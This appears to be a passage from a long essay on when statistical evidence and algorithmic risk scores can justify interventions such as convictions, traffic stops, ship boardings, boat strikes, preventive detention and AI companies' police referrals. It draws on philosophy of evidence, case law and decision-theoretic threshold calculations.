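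Enoch and colleagues do not think that courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose, for their children, between a legal system that convicts only when its courts know that the accused is guilty and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They regard a preference for the first as a kind of fetishism. They distrust statistical evidence for a practical reason, which builds on work by the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. If John knows that the court will convict him because of what the crowd did, he has no reason to buy a ticket.

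Gardiner objects that few crimes are like this. If a would-be mugger stays at home, there is usually no mugging and no trial, so he still has a reason to stay at home. This is a good objection for trials, but a weaker one for risk scores, which authorities calculate before any new crime. A man whose score depends on his age and criminal record will face the same supervision next month whether or not he is planning anything. He still has reasons to obey the law, such as the threat of prison, but the score adds nothing to them.

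Smith's own proposal is *normic support*. Evidence gives an accusation this support if, given the evidence, innocence would need more explanation than guilt. If an eyewitness's testimony is false, there must be an explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo on the bus. But no explanation is needed if John turns out to be one of the few who paid, because we already know that a few people did. Judges can apply this test, unlike sensitivity, using only the evidence in front of them.

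*Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann's reply to Smith, describes Luis, a 22-year-old political science student who attends a bullfight. Only 300 of the 1,000 spectators paid, and anonymous activists left flyers claiming responsibility for the gatecrashing. According to statistics presented in court, 86 per cent of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83 per cent of people with his kind of academic background. If Luis bought a ticket, we would want an explanation, such as that his sister was one of the bullfighters. His presence makes sense if he came to protest, so the evidence passes Smith's test. But the evidence consists entirely of facts about crowds and students, and a court should not find against him on that basis.

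Of these imaginary defendants, Luis most resembles someone with a high risk score. A model can combine group frequencies until it would seem strange for the subject to be innocent, even though nobody has seen him do anything wrong. Smith also admits that his test is hard to reconcile with DNA evidence. When police find a suspect only through a database match, the match may be a coincidence. That would be extremely unlikely but would need no special explanation, and some courts have convicted on little more than such a match.

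In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge. To know something, a person must be able to rule out the relevant alternatives, meaning the other possibilities worth taking seriously. When a court judges John, one such possibility is that he is among the few who paid. Footage of him climbing the fence could rule that out, but the ticket figures cannot, because they would be the same if he had paid.

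A convincing forgery is a problem for this view. Suppose someone frames John with a fake video that no expert could detect. The jury has considered every possibility it had reason to consider, and most people would say the prosecution met its burden. But the jury does not know that John climbed the fence, because he didn't. Moss's defenders could reply that the jury broke the standard but was not to blame. They would still have to explain why a parent should prefer courts that insist on knowledge to courts that convict fewer innocent people.

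### Schauer's reply

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that all evidence is probabilistic and that supposedly individual evidence also rests on generalisations. A jury believes an eyewitness because people who see something in good light usually describe it correctly. Enoch and colleagues, who defend the distinction between statistical and individual evidence, concede that of 100 buses their witness identifies as Blue Bus, about 30 will belong to someone else. An experienced officer who distrusts a nervous traveller is also relying on frequencies, though he has never counted them. If Schauer is right, courts that reject good statistics only make more mistakes. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), an article in a Florida law review, argues more narrowly that there may be reasons besides accuracy not to believe something on statistics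 alone, but that it does not automatically follow that courts should never hold anyone responsible on that basis.

Schauer's argument refutes the common complaint that risk scores reduce a person to a number, since one could also put a number on an eyewitness's reliability. Smith discusses a case in which a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz responsible for damage by a yellow truck bearing its logo, after hearing that Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks. He argues that this evidence was not purely statistical, because the logo was already a sign that Hertz owned the truck, and the percentage only measured how reliable that sign was.

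But only some generalisations distinguish one person from another. The eyewitness's reliability matters to John's case because she was looking at him, while the figure for the crowd applies equally to John and to the woman in the next seat, who paid. John can also challenge the eyewitness's account by showing that she was facing the wrong way. He can answer the crowd figure only by proving his innocence, which he is not supposed to have to do.

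Philosophers have not found a definition of individual evidence that survives every counterexample, but officials can still use the proposals as questions to ask before they act. Smith's is the most practical because an officer can apply it without knowing whether the person is guilty. The officer asks what would have to be true if the person were innocent, and whether that would be unusual.

### From verdicts to searches

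The prison authorities should not convict a man because 99 of the 100 prisoners in the yard attacked the guard, but they may surely start an inquiry by questioning all 100 and looking at their knuckles. Statistical evidence seems good enough to justify a mild check that could settle the matter, provided that everyone the statistic applies to has to undergo it. American law allows some checks of this kind. In *Michigan v. Sitz* (1990), the Supreme Court let police briefly stop every driver at a checkpoint to look for drunk drivers, without suspecting any of them in particular.

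A search is harder to justify. Gardiner imagines police searching underage students as they arrive at a party, because reliable studies have found underage drinking to be ubiquitous at most undergraduate house parties. Many of the students will have alcohol, and the search will quickly show who does. But the search itself is an intrusion, and a student who never drinks can avoid it only by staying away from parties. If the police instead see a student being sick in the bushes, they have a reason to search that student in particular.

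In the United States, police need *reasonable suspicion* to stop someone briefly, a standard the Supreme Court introduced in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Gardiner reports that writers usually put it at between 10 and 50 per cent confidence that the person is involved in crime. They usually put *probable cause*, which police need for an arrest or a fuller search, at 30 to 60 per cent. The Court described reasonable suspicion in words rather than percentages. It required an officer to be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", which restricts the kind of evidence as well as the amount.

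Two airport cases show roughly where the limit lies. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), a drug agent had stopped a man who arrived early in the morning from Fort Lauderdale, a source of cocaine, with only a shoulder bag, and who seemed to be hiding that he had a companion. The Supreme Court found these facts insufficient to justify the stop, since most of them described "a very large category of presumably innocent travelers". In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), agents had stopped a man who paid $2,100 in cash for two tickets and used a name that did not match the listing for his telephone number. He had flown from Honolulu to Miami, a round trip of about 20 hours, and stayed only 48 hours. Each of these facts was consistent with innocence, but the Court held that together they justified the stop, even though they also appeared in the agents' profile of a typical drug courier.

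The decisions fit Smith's question fairly well, because an early flight with a small bag needs no special explanation, while a two-day trip from Hawaii to Miami, paid for in cash and booked under a doubtful name, does.

### When a warship may board

On the high seas, a ship is normally under the authority of the country whose flag it flies, and warships of other countries must leave it alone. Article 110 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea contains the main exceptions, which Deligiannis Virvos, De Lucia and Solski, in *Interceptions in the high seas*, set out. Unless a treaty or the flag state's consent provides another power, a warship may board a foreign ship only if there are reasonable grounds to suspect one of the following:

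- The ship is engaged in piracy.
- The ship is engaged in the slave trade.
- The ship is making unauthorised broadcasts over which the warship's country has jurisdiction.
- The ship has no nationality.
- The ship really has the same nationality as the warship, though it flies a foreign flag or refuses to show one.

Drug smuggling, breaches of sanctions and sabotage are not on the list. Each ground on it concerns what the ship is or is doing at the time. Piracy comes closest to an exception, because Article 103 counts a ship as a pirate ship if the people in control intend to use it for piracy. But that intention already exists before anyone acts on it, as it does in a conspiracy.

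Two tanker boardings in 2026 show how governments work within these limits. French naval forces boarded the *Grinch* in the Mediterranean on 22 January, citing Article 110 and a suspicion that the tanker was sailing under a false flag. *Europe Signals New Phase in Shadow Fleet Enforcement* (Schuler, 2026) reports that President Macron linked the seizure to the war in Ukraine, which he said Russia's shadow fleet helps to finance. In June, British forces boarded the *Smyrtos* in international waters in the English Channel. According to the law firm Duane Morris, Britain cited the same article in its press release, along with reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship had no nationality. The *Smyrtos* claimed the flag of Cameroon, but Cameroon had reportedly expelled the ship from its register, and the ship had changed flags several times since Britain sanctioned it in July 2025.

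Both governments relied on a suspected fact about the ship's registration as their legal ground, not on a forecast of sabotage. An official can check that fact by asking the country whose flag the ship flies, and the owners can answer the suspicion by producing a valid registration. The governments also had wider reasons for wanting to stop these tankers, which may have included fear of what the shadow fleet might do next.

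People sometimes still disagree after a ship's nationality has been checked. The United States tried to intercept the tanker *Bella 1* on 20 December 2025. Its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull ten days later, and by 1 January the ship was in Russia's register under the name *Marinera*. American forces seized it on 7 January. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues consider the boarding illegal because Russia had registered the ship and repeatedly said so. Jennifer Parker, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thinks it was probably lawful because the convention restricts changes of flag during a voyage, though she accepts that online registration at sea raises a new question. They disagree about whether the ship had a valid nationality on 7 January, and neither side needs to predict what the crew would have done.

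Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues point out that the convention allows a warship to board and inspect a ship without nationality but does not mention seizing it, and lawyers disagree about whether the warship's country needs some further connection with the ship to do so.

A high score from Nordic Warden therefore does not give a foreign navy grounds under Article 110 to board the tanker waiting above a Baltic cable. If the tanker's registration is in order, a navy that fears sabotage on the high seas must find another legal power, ask the flag state for permission or keep watching. Parker says that states that register ships with little real connection to them commonly give permission, as Panama did when the United States boarded the *Centuries* in December 2025.

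### Drivers with suspicious patterns

The US Border Patrol applies forecasts to drivers on ordinary roads. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a network of cameras that reads number plates across much of the country. An algorithm flags vehicles whose origin, destination or route looks suspicious, and agents may then ask local police to stop the driver. Agents have been suspicious of drivers for, among other things, using backcountry roads, driving rental cars and making short trips to the border region. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route.

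In 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, met a colleague and went with her to a business meeting. Federal agents knew about the trip and asked sheriff's deputies to stop him. The deputies kept him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. One deputy, Joel Babb, said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott is suing, and his lawyers take the remark to mean that most such searches fail. A former agent in California told reporters that the programme found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official elsewhere knew of no successes based on licence-plate patterns alone. These are personal impressions, and the true rate is unknown.

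Financial data can lead to a stop in the same way. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, published in September 2026, revealed that Border Patrol, part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. These teams analyse financial activity and other data and pass their findings to local police, who stop people they do not suspect of any specific crime. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, one of those people was Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana in May when police stopped him for an obstructed number plate. They charged him with driving under the influence.

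Techdirt's *Predictive policing*, quoting the original report, cites a document in which the agent behind the tip refers to "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Even if that is accurate, the agent had a greater need to know what share of people with Olson's pattern deal in drugs. Perhaps most drug dealers make frequent cash deposits, but so do restaurants and market traders, and there are far more of them. Olson was charged with drunk or drugged driving, which does not confirm the tip because the pattern supposedly indicated a different offence.

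American courts seldom have to decide whether such a pattern gave police reasonable suspicion to begin a stop. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that police may stop a driver who has broken a traffic rule, whatever the officers' real motive. The traffic offence is then the legal ground for the stop, and reports often leave out the federal tip. The pattern may matter later if police prolong the stop beyond the time the traffic matter takes, because the Court held in *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) that they need a further reason to do so.

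This is uncomfortably similar to the cases of the *Grinch* and the *Smyrtos*, in which governments also had one reason for choosing the ship and another for boarding it. The cases differ in how many innocent subjects the official ground covers. Few honest ships sail without a valid registration, so Article 110 still protects most shipping when a navy has other motives. But almost every driver breaks some traffic rule on a long journey. Babb testified that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". Because nearly every driver gives police a legal ground for a stop, the law leaves the choice of whom to stop to the algorithm.

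*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) uses "synthetic suspicion" for cases in which AI creates the justification for a police action. It also describes software that rates how likely a person is to be at a given address, which immigration officers use to find people to deport. An officer who had used the software to choose the site of a raid told an Oregon court that he did not know what data its recommendations were based on. An officer in that position can state no specific facts, only that the software made a recommendation.

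### When a person's own conduct is enough

Conduct supports suspicion of a particular person only if it sets him apart from innocent people who do much the same thing. A driver's choice of route does not by itself make suspicion based on that route individualised, just as John's choice to enter the arena did not make suspicion of him individualised.

Schott's trip had an ordinary innocent explanation. Business travellers stay overnight in hotels and meet colleagues, and the agents had learned of his meeting. Suppose instead that a driver leaves the highway just before a Border Patrol checkpoint, follows a dirt track around it and rejoins the highway on the other side, three times in a week. He may be visiting a ranch, but he now has something to explain. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the stop of a minivan on an unpaved road that smugglers used to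 get around a checkpoint. The van had appeared there as agents were changing shifts, and the driver and his passengers had behaved oddly. The justices said that courts should consider such facts together instead of dismissing each one because it has an innocent explanation.

Whether conduct needs explaining also depends on whom the authorities compare the person with. In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo at Border Patrol's request. He was driving to the border with parcels that families in South Carolina were sending to Mexico. The search found no contraband, but the police arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer told Tau and Burke that the money came from customers who are used to paying in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges, and the employer says he spent about $20,000 on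 legal fees. A long drive to the border with that much cash looks unusual for an average American but normal for a driver in this business.

Unusual behaviour is not enough by itself to justify suspicion. Someone who drives to every lighthouse on the Gulf coast in two days is behaving very unusually, but not like a smuggler. Under the British guidance on delaying payments, an unusual payment is likewise not enough by itself. A pattern counts against someone only if it is much more common among people committing a particular offence than among people who are not. An officer who cannot name the offence cannot make that comparison, which is a serious weakness in stops of people whom nobody suspects of a specific crime.

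An officer who receives an algorithmic tip should be able to name the suspected offence, describe the suspicious conduct without mentioning the score, and say why an innocent person in similar circumstances would be unlikely to behave that way. For example, a model can search millions of journeys and find a driver who made three detours around a checkpoint, which no human would find among so many. The detours then justify the stop, just as they would if an agent had seen them from a parked car. If the officer can say only that the software rated the driver as high risk, he has statistical evidence, which may justify looking at the data again but not stopping the car.

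This approach also gives people better incentives. Drivers can avoid suspicion by not dodging checkpoints, which burdens honest people little. But if short trips to the border are enough to raise suspicion, honest drivers can avoid it only by giving up lawful journeys. Senator Edward Markey raised a similar worry in a letter to the agency, writing that surveillance on this scale "chills lawful expression and assembly" (quoted in OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program*, 2025).

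The same questions apply to a vessel score. If a ship switches off its AIS signal, meets another vessel at night and sits lower in the water afterwards, its captain should be able to explain this conduct. The ship's owner may also be based in a secretive jurisdiction, but so are the owners of many ships that operate legally.

Criminal records are a harder case because a man's convictions are facts about what he himself did, unlike the habits of other students or spectators. But Enoch and colleagues suggest that character evidence can be seen as statistical evidence within one life, since it concerns how a person tends to act, not what he did on the occasion in question. American courts have traditionally excluded most character evidence when deciding guilt but allowed it at sentencing. Recidivism scores are statistical in both ways, because they combine a man's record with the reoffending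 rates of other people who have similar records.

Some evidence about a future act is individualised. If a man texts his former partner that he will attack her on Friday, the intention behind the message may also cause the attack, and this is the kind of common cause Thomson had in mind. Police who act on the message are responding to something he has done. If they have only his risk score, they know how often men like him reoffend, but they have no equivalent of a ship's hold or flag register to check that could show he will not.

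## How probable an act must be before intervening

Evidence about what a particular person has done can still mislead, so anyone acting on it also has to decide how large a chance of error to accept. That should depend on what a mistake would do to the person. A bank that delays a payment by a day can accept a much higher chance of error than a court that sends people to prison.

### The threshold formula

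Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is correct. Let *B* be the net benefit of a correct intervention, meaning the harm it prevents minus the cost of carrying it out. Let *C* be the cost of a mistaken intervention, including the harm to the innocent subject. Compared with doing nothing, intervening gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It does more good than harm on average if

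*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct intervention does good, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a mistake does ten times as much harm, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 per cent, which is within the usual range for "beyond reasonable doubt". The English jurist William Blackstone used this ten-to-one ratio in the 1760s when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

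The values in this table are invented:

| Intervention | Net benefit if correct (*B*) | Cost if mistaken (*C*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day hold on a £1,000 payment | £490 | £20 | 4% |
| Boarding a ship | £185,000 | £20,000 | 10% |
| One year's detention | £240,000 | £300,000 | 56% |

For the payment, suppose a call from the bank costs £10 and persuades half of deceived customers not to pay. A correct hold then saves £500 on average, less the £10 for the call. A mistaken one costs £10 for the call and £10 for the customer's trouble. For the ship, suppose the smuggled cargo would do £200,000 of harm, a boarding costs the authorities £15,000, and an innocent crew loses another £5,000 in time and privacy. For detention, suppose the man would otherwise commit an assault that does £300,000 of harm, a year in prison costs the state £60,000, and a year of an innocent man's life is worth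 £240,000.

The invented payment model had a precision of 7.4 per cent, so holding the payments it flagged would be worthwhile on average. But the threshold applies to each payment separately, and some flagged payments may have only a 1 per cent chance of being fraudulent. The threshold is also higher for smaller payments. On a £40 payment, *B* falls to £10 and the threshold rises to 67 per cent, so a bank should let most small payments through even when they look odd.

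Detention is much harder to justify. A man at the bottom of the probation service's "very high" band has a 6.9 per cent chance of a proven serious offence within two years, far below the 56 per cent threshold. The table also favours the authorities by counting the lost year as a loss only if the man would not have offended. He loses the year either way, and he has not yet done anything to deserve it. If his loss counts in both cases, *B* falls to zero and the threshold rises to 100 per cent.

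The result also depends on whose interests the decision-maker counts. If a British bank considers only its own money, *C* is roughly the price of a phone call, and it will hold more payments than is good for its customers.

Finally, the formula compares an intervention with doing nothing, but officials usually have other choices. Detaining a ship's crew might pass the test even though searching the hold first would be better.

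### Proportionality, and whether rights are costs

The American law professor Christopher Slobogin has long defended a related idea, the *proportionality principle*, which holds that police should need stronger justification for more intrusive actions. He applied it to surveillance in *Privacy at Risk* (2007). He and the psychologist Joseph Schumacher had asked members of the public to rate how intrusive different kinds of search are, to avoid relying on judges' guesses. Slobogin has also applied the principle to people whom the state considers dangerous, so that longer or stricter confinement requires a higher probability of harm. The principle creates a sliding scale, whereas American law mostly uses two thresholds, reasonable suspicion and probable cause.

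In its basic form, the principle sets the threshold by the intrusion alone, while the formula also lets a large *B* lower it. The formula lets police search a flat on much weaker suspicion if they are looking for a bomb than if they are looking for a stolen bicycle, and most people would agree with that. But it also gives officials a reason to exaggerate the harm they fear, and the intrusiveness of a search is easier to check than the harm it will prevent. Slobogin's principle is therefore the better rule for routine police work, with an exception for real emergencies.

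Some philosophers object to the whole calculation. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of good results. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), compared them to trumps in a card game. On this view, no benefit to others is large enough to outweigh an innocent man's freedom. If a feared attack is so terrible that *B* is a hundred times *C*, the threshold is just under 1 per cent, and the calculation would allow police to lock up a hundred people while expecting 99 of them to be harmless.

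A defender of the formula can respond by raising *C*. But a large enough *B* will outweigh any finite *C*, and an infinite *C* would rule out all arrests, since police will always arrest some innocent people. So those who believe in rights of this kind still have to say which interventions those rights forbid.

The formula is more convincing when the people harmed by mistaken interventions also share the benefits. A customer whose genuine payment is held for a day has the same protection when a scammer calls her next month, and she might well choose that arrangement in advance. A man held in preventive detention for a year gets no comparable benefit. The formula is therefore most convincing for payment holds and brief searches. For detention or killing, passing the threshold should be necessary but not enough.

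### What the Coast Guard found on 212 boats

Authorities seldom publish how often their searches fail, but the US Coast Guard has. Hill, in *Even as U.S. Blows Up Boats, Coast Guard Captures Others at Sea*, quotes a letter from the head of the service that Senator Rand Paul released in December 2025. It covers suspected drug-smuggling vessels that the service's ships interdicted on their way towards the United States between 1 September 2024 and 7 October 2025:

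| Area | Interdicted | No contraband | No contraband and no apparent federal offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All waters | 212 | 41 (19%) | 24 (11%) |
| Caribbean | 69 | 14 (20%) | 11 (16%) |
| Off Venezuela (part of the Caribbean total) | 14 | 3 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

The Coast Guard therefore found contraband on 171 of the 212 boats, a precision of 81 per cent, which is far above the invented 10 per cent threshold for a boarding. By the same formula, with 171 successes and 41 failures, the interdictions were worthwhile overall if the loss from a fruitless one was less than about 4.2 times the gain from a successful one.

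That seems very likely, although some interdictions were rougher than a delay and a search. The service used non-lethal force 105 times to warn or disable boats that did not comply. If some of the 24 apparently innocent crews were on those boats, the mistakes did more harm than is assumed in the table.

The Coast Guard has a limited number of ships and sensibly sends them after the boats most likely to carry drugs. Its precision of 81 per cent therefore need not mean that it is too cautious, even though a boat with a 30 per cent chance of carrying drugs would also pass the test.

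A finding of "no contraband" does not always mean that the suspicion was wrong, because crews sometimes throw their cargo overboard. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told PolitiFact that it was unclear how the Coast Guard counts such cases in its annual statistics. By those statistics, the Coast Guard disrupted drug runs in 91 of 125 interdictions, or 73 per cent, in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 59 per cent in 2021. A review of the data for 2021 to 2023 found that some records lacked seizure results or the required documents.

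### Boarding and lethal strikes

Since early September 2025 the US military has also been destroying suspected drug boats from the air. A strike on 19 September 2026 killed four people and was the 70th the military had made public, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Destroys 70th Suspected Drug Boat*. The maritime lawyer Lewis (2026) notes in *Recent Changes in U.S. At-Sea Interdiction of Illicit Narcotics* that other counts range from the 60s to 78.

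The Maritime Executive describes American operations as lethal for crews when only aircraft are involved and non-lethal when Coast Guard or Marine Corps teams can board. In the two weeks before the September strike, marines boarded two boats that supplied smugglers with fuel, removed the crews and handed them to Ecuador before blowing up the boats.

The military has told the public little about how it chooses its targets, so we can't assume that AI chooses them. Whether AI or a human analyst makes the estimate, the military has to decide how sure to be before acting.

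The government's legal case begins with the claim that the United States is in an armed conflict with Latin American drug cartels. It told Congress in October 2025 that it regarded people smuggling for the cartels as unlawful combatants. In war, soldiers may kill enemy fighters without trying to arrest them or showing that each one is about to attack. According to press accounts of a Justice Department opinion, government lawyers also regard the drugs as a military target because selling them pays for the cartels' weapons.

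Critics reply that there is no such war. International law recognises an armed conflict with a non-state group only if the group is organised and the fighting reaches a certain intensity, and smuggling cocaine is a crime, however many people the drug kills. Outside war, officers may use lethal force only to protect life from an imminent threat. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, said in October 2025 that nobody on the boats appeared to pose such a threat, based on the little information the United States had released. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Coast Guard Sees No Drop in Cocaine Boat Traffic* (2025) cites an NBC report that Southern Command's top lawyer had warned that the strikes would be unlawful killings. Lewis writes that a UN Human Rights Council report of 21 September 2026 concluded that the strikes broke international law and could amount to crimes against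 humanity.

The critics argue that the military may not kill a crew even if it is certain the boat is full of cocaine, in which case *p* does not matter. If the government is right, *p* still matters, because the laws of war require attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify a target.

The same disagreement affects *B*. A strike on the right boat stops its cargo but also kills the crew for an offence that American courts punish with prison. If those deaths count as a serious loss, *B* may be negative, and then no probability is high enough to justify a strike. People who regard the crew as enemy fighters will weigh the deaths differently.

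The government's treatment of the crews it captures makes the higher value of *B* hard to defend. According to the New York Times article that Hill quotes, the attorney general told prosecutors in February 2025 to mostly stop charging low-level smugglers, and the Coast Guard has since sent most of the people it catches home. An agent told the newspaper that the government was killing people as "so dangerous and so horrible" while deporting others because their offences were "so minor". When a ship is close enough to board, a strike kills people and loses evidence, along with any information the crew could give about smuggling routes. The case for strikes is strongest when no ship can arrive in time, or when the fear of being killed keeps other smugglers ashore.

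### Can the Coast Guard's error rate apply to the strikes?

If the 70 strikes had the Coast Guard's error rates, they would have hit about 14 boats with no contraband, including about eight whose crews had committed no apparent federal offence. These figures are an illustration rather than an estimate, because the military may have had better intelligence about the boats it struck, and Caulkins told PolitiFact that "people with fingers on the trigger" may demand much more certainty. The Coast Guard can reasonably act on weaker evidence because a boarding party can correct a mistake.

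But a pilot cannot look in the hold, and there is little public evidence that the military is more certain. For the strike of 19 September, Southern Command cited confirmed intelligence and the boat's position on "established narco-trafficking routes". Being on a common smuggling route is statistical evidence, because fishing boats and ferries may use the same waters. The intelligence may have been specific to this boat, but the public cannot check it. The Maritime Executive observed that the boat was moving at moderate speed and had a cluttered upper deck or canopy, unlike most of the stripped-down boats that smugglers use. A large secondary explosion followed the strike, possibly from fuel. Lewis points out that strikes usually destroy the cargo that could have shown whether the boats were smuggling drugs.

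Evidence about deterrence is thin and covers only the first months. From September to November 2025, the military destroyed 22 boats and killed 83 people, while the Coast Guard interdicted 38 boats, three more than in the same months of 2024. The Coast Guard's Atlantic commander said in November that "business is good for us". But Terry Cole, head of the Drug Enforcement Administration, said cocaine prices were rising in Central America and the Caribbean because smugglers had to pay more for crews, boats and engines. The Maritime Executive notes that the extra Coast Guard seizures could explain the higher prices just as well as the strikes could.

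Neither figure measures traffic directly. The Coast Guard may catch more boats because it patrols more or has better information, even if fewer boats set out. Still, a large fall in smuggling would probably have made the previous year's total harder to match, so the early evidence gives little support to the claim that the strikes deter smugglers.

### Rare and grave acts

Homicide has the opposite problem from payment fraud. Preventing a killing is worth so much that acting is justified under the formula even at a low probability, but killings are so rare that even a good model will mostly flag people who would never kill.

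In April 2025 Statewatch published documents about a research programme at the UK Ministry of Justice, first called the Homicide Prediction Project and later Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment. Researchers combined police and government records, including data from Greater Manchester Police, to look for characteristics that might identify people more likely to kill. Statewatch said the programme used data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. It believed these included victims and people without convictions, and that the records covered mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry said it had only used data on people with at least one conviction, and that the work was for research.

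In a hypothetical population of 500,000 people, 100 will kill someone in the next year. A model that correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 5,079 people in total. Its precision, the share of flagged people who will kill, is 1.6 per cent. If the model wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it would still flag 500 people who would not kill anyone, and its precision would be 14 per cent.

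*The Economic and Social Costs of Crime* (Heeks and colleagues, Home Office, 2018) puts the cost of a homicide at about £3.2 million. With this figure and the earlier values for a year in prison, the threshold for detention falls from 56 per cent to about 9 per cent. Only the better model's list meets it. The authorities would then lock up 580 people for a year to stop 80 killings, and 500 of those people would not have killed anyone. Many people who accept the arithmetic would still refuse to do this, which is good evidence that they do not treat the loss of freedom only as a cost.

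Milder interventions are easier to justify if they work. Suppose that extra visits from a probation officer cost £2,000 a person and prevent one in twenty of the homicides that would otherwise happen. The threshold is then 1.25 per cent, and even the ordinary model's list meets it. But if the visits prevent only one in a hundred, the threshold rises to 6.25 per cent and the list no longer meets it. The decision therefore depends on how well the visits work, which cannot be learned from a better forecast.

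At such low thresholds, small errors in *p* also matter, because the difference between a 1 per cent and a 2 per cent chance could decide whether a man is visited. England and Wales have only a few hundred homicides a year, so analysts have few cases to check whether a score is right.

The problem largely disappears if the intervention is good for the person even when the forecast is wrong. Voluntary drug treatment or help with housing may benefit a man who would never have hurt anyone. *C* is then close to zero or negative, and the authorities need a score only to decide who should get help first.

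### A user whom OpenAI did not report

AI companies face the same choice when a user's conversations suggest violence. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and managers decided against it, according to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The company banned the account, but she opened another. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother, her younger brother and six people at the local secondary school, and then herself.

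In 2025, OpenAI's criterion for referring an account to police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account. She added that OpenAI had since made the criterion more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She said the company would now refer the same account to police.

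OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but the evidence that reviewers will accept has changed. Trained staff examine conversations that automated systems flag, more serious cases get a deeper investigation, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones.

OpenAI changed its criterion in the months before the letter but did not tell Global News exactly when. The date matters because, if the change came before the attack, OpenAI could have reviewed accounts it had already banned. Diab reports in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that OpenAI agreed to do this in March 2026, after the attack.

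Whether the original decision was a mistake depends partly on how serious an attack OpenAI had reason to fear. Suppose that a needless referral costs £5,000 in police time and distress, and that police would prevent one in ten of the attacks they hear about. For an attack that kills eight people, the threshold is about 0.2 per cent, or one in 500. But OpenAI did not know in 2025 that the attack would be that large. Heeks and colleagues put the cost of an ordinary violent offence with injury at about £14,000. If reviewers fear an offence of that kind, the threshold is 78 per cent. The threshold should be much nearer the lower figure for somebody who describes shootings than for somebody who talks about punching a neighbour.

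Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, doubts that AI companies can make these estimates. People use chatbots to write crime novels, play games and vent their anger, and a company sees only their words. Police in Tumbler Ridge knew far more about the shooter. They had attended her home for several mental health crises, and had seized guns from the household and later returned them to their lawful owner. She had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. A report from OpenAI might therefore have changed nothing.

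Yet the same facts support a referral. OpenAI had the conversations and the police knew about the guns and the crises, so together they could have made a better estimate than either could alone. Passing on the information need not have led to more than another visit. Requiring signs of a target, a method and a date was reasonable for an emergency response but too strict for a referral.

This does not mean that the law should require companies to report every doubtful case. Diab argues that companies would report too much to protect themselves, leaving police to sort through the reports. Each false positive would then increase *C*, because officers checking a novelist's plot cannot visit someone dangerous. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, thinks that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better in hindsight, but that low reporting standards would expose innocent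 users to police investigations. He wants companies to disclose their criteria and publish how many reports they make to the authorities each year.

OpenAI said on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figures for arrests or charges, no breakdown by country and no total for an earlier quarter. So nobody outside OpenAI can work out the precision of its referrals, or whether its new criterion has made much difference. Two or three referrals a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users do not suggest that OpenAI is overwhelming the police. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027.

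A referral can lead to far more than a visit from the police. In one case that OpenAI linked to as an example, the company told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer says that he is innocent and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have led to the detention of a man who had no intention of killing him.

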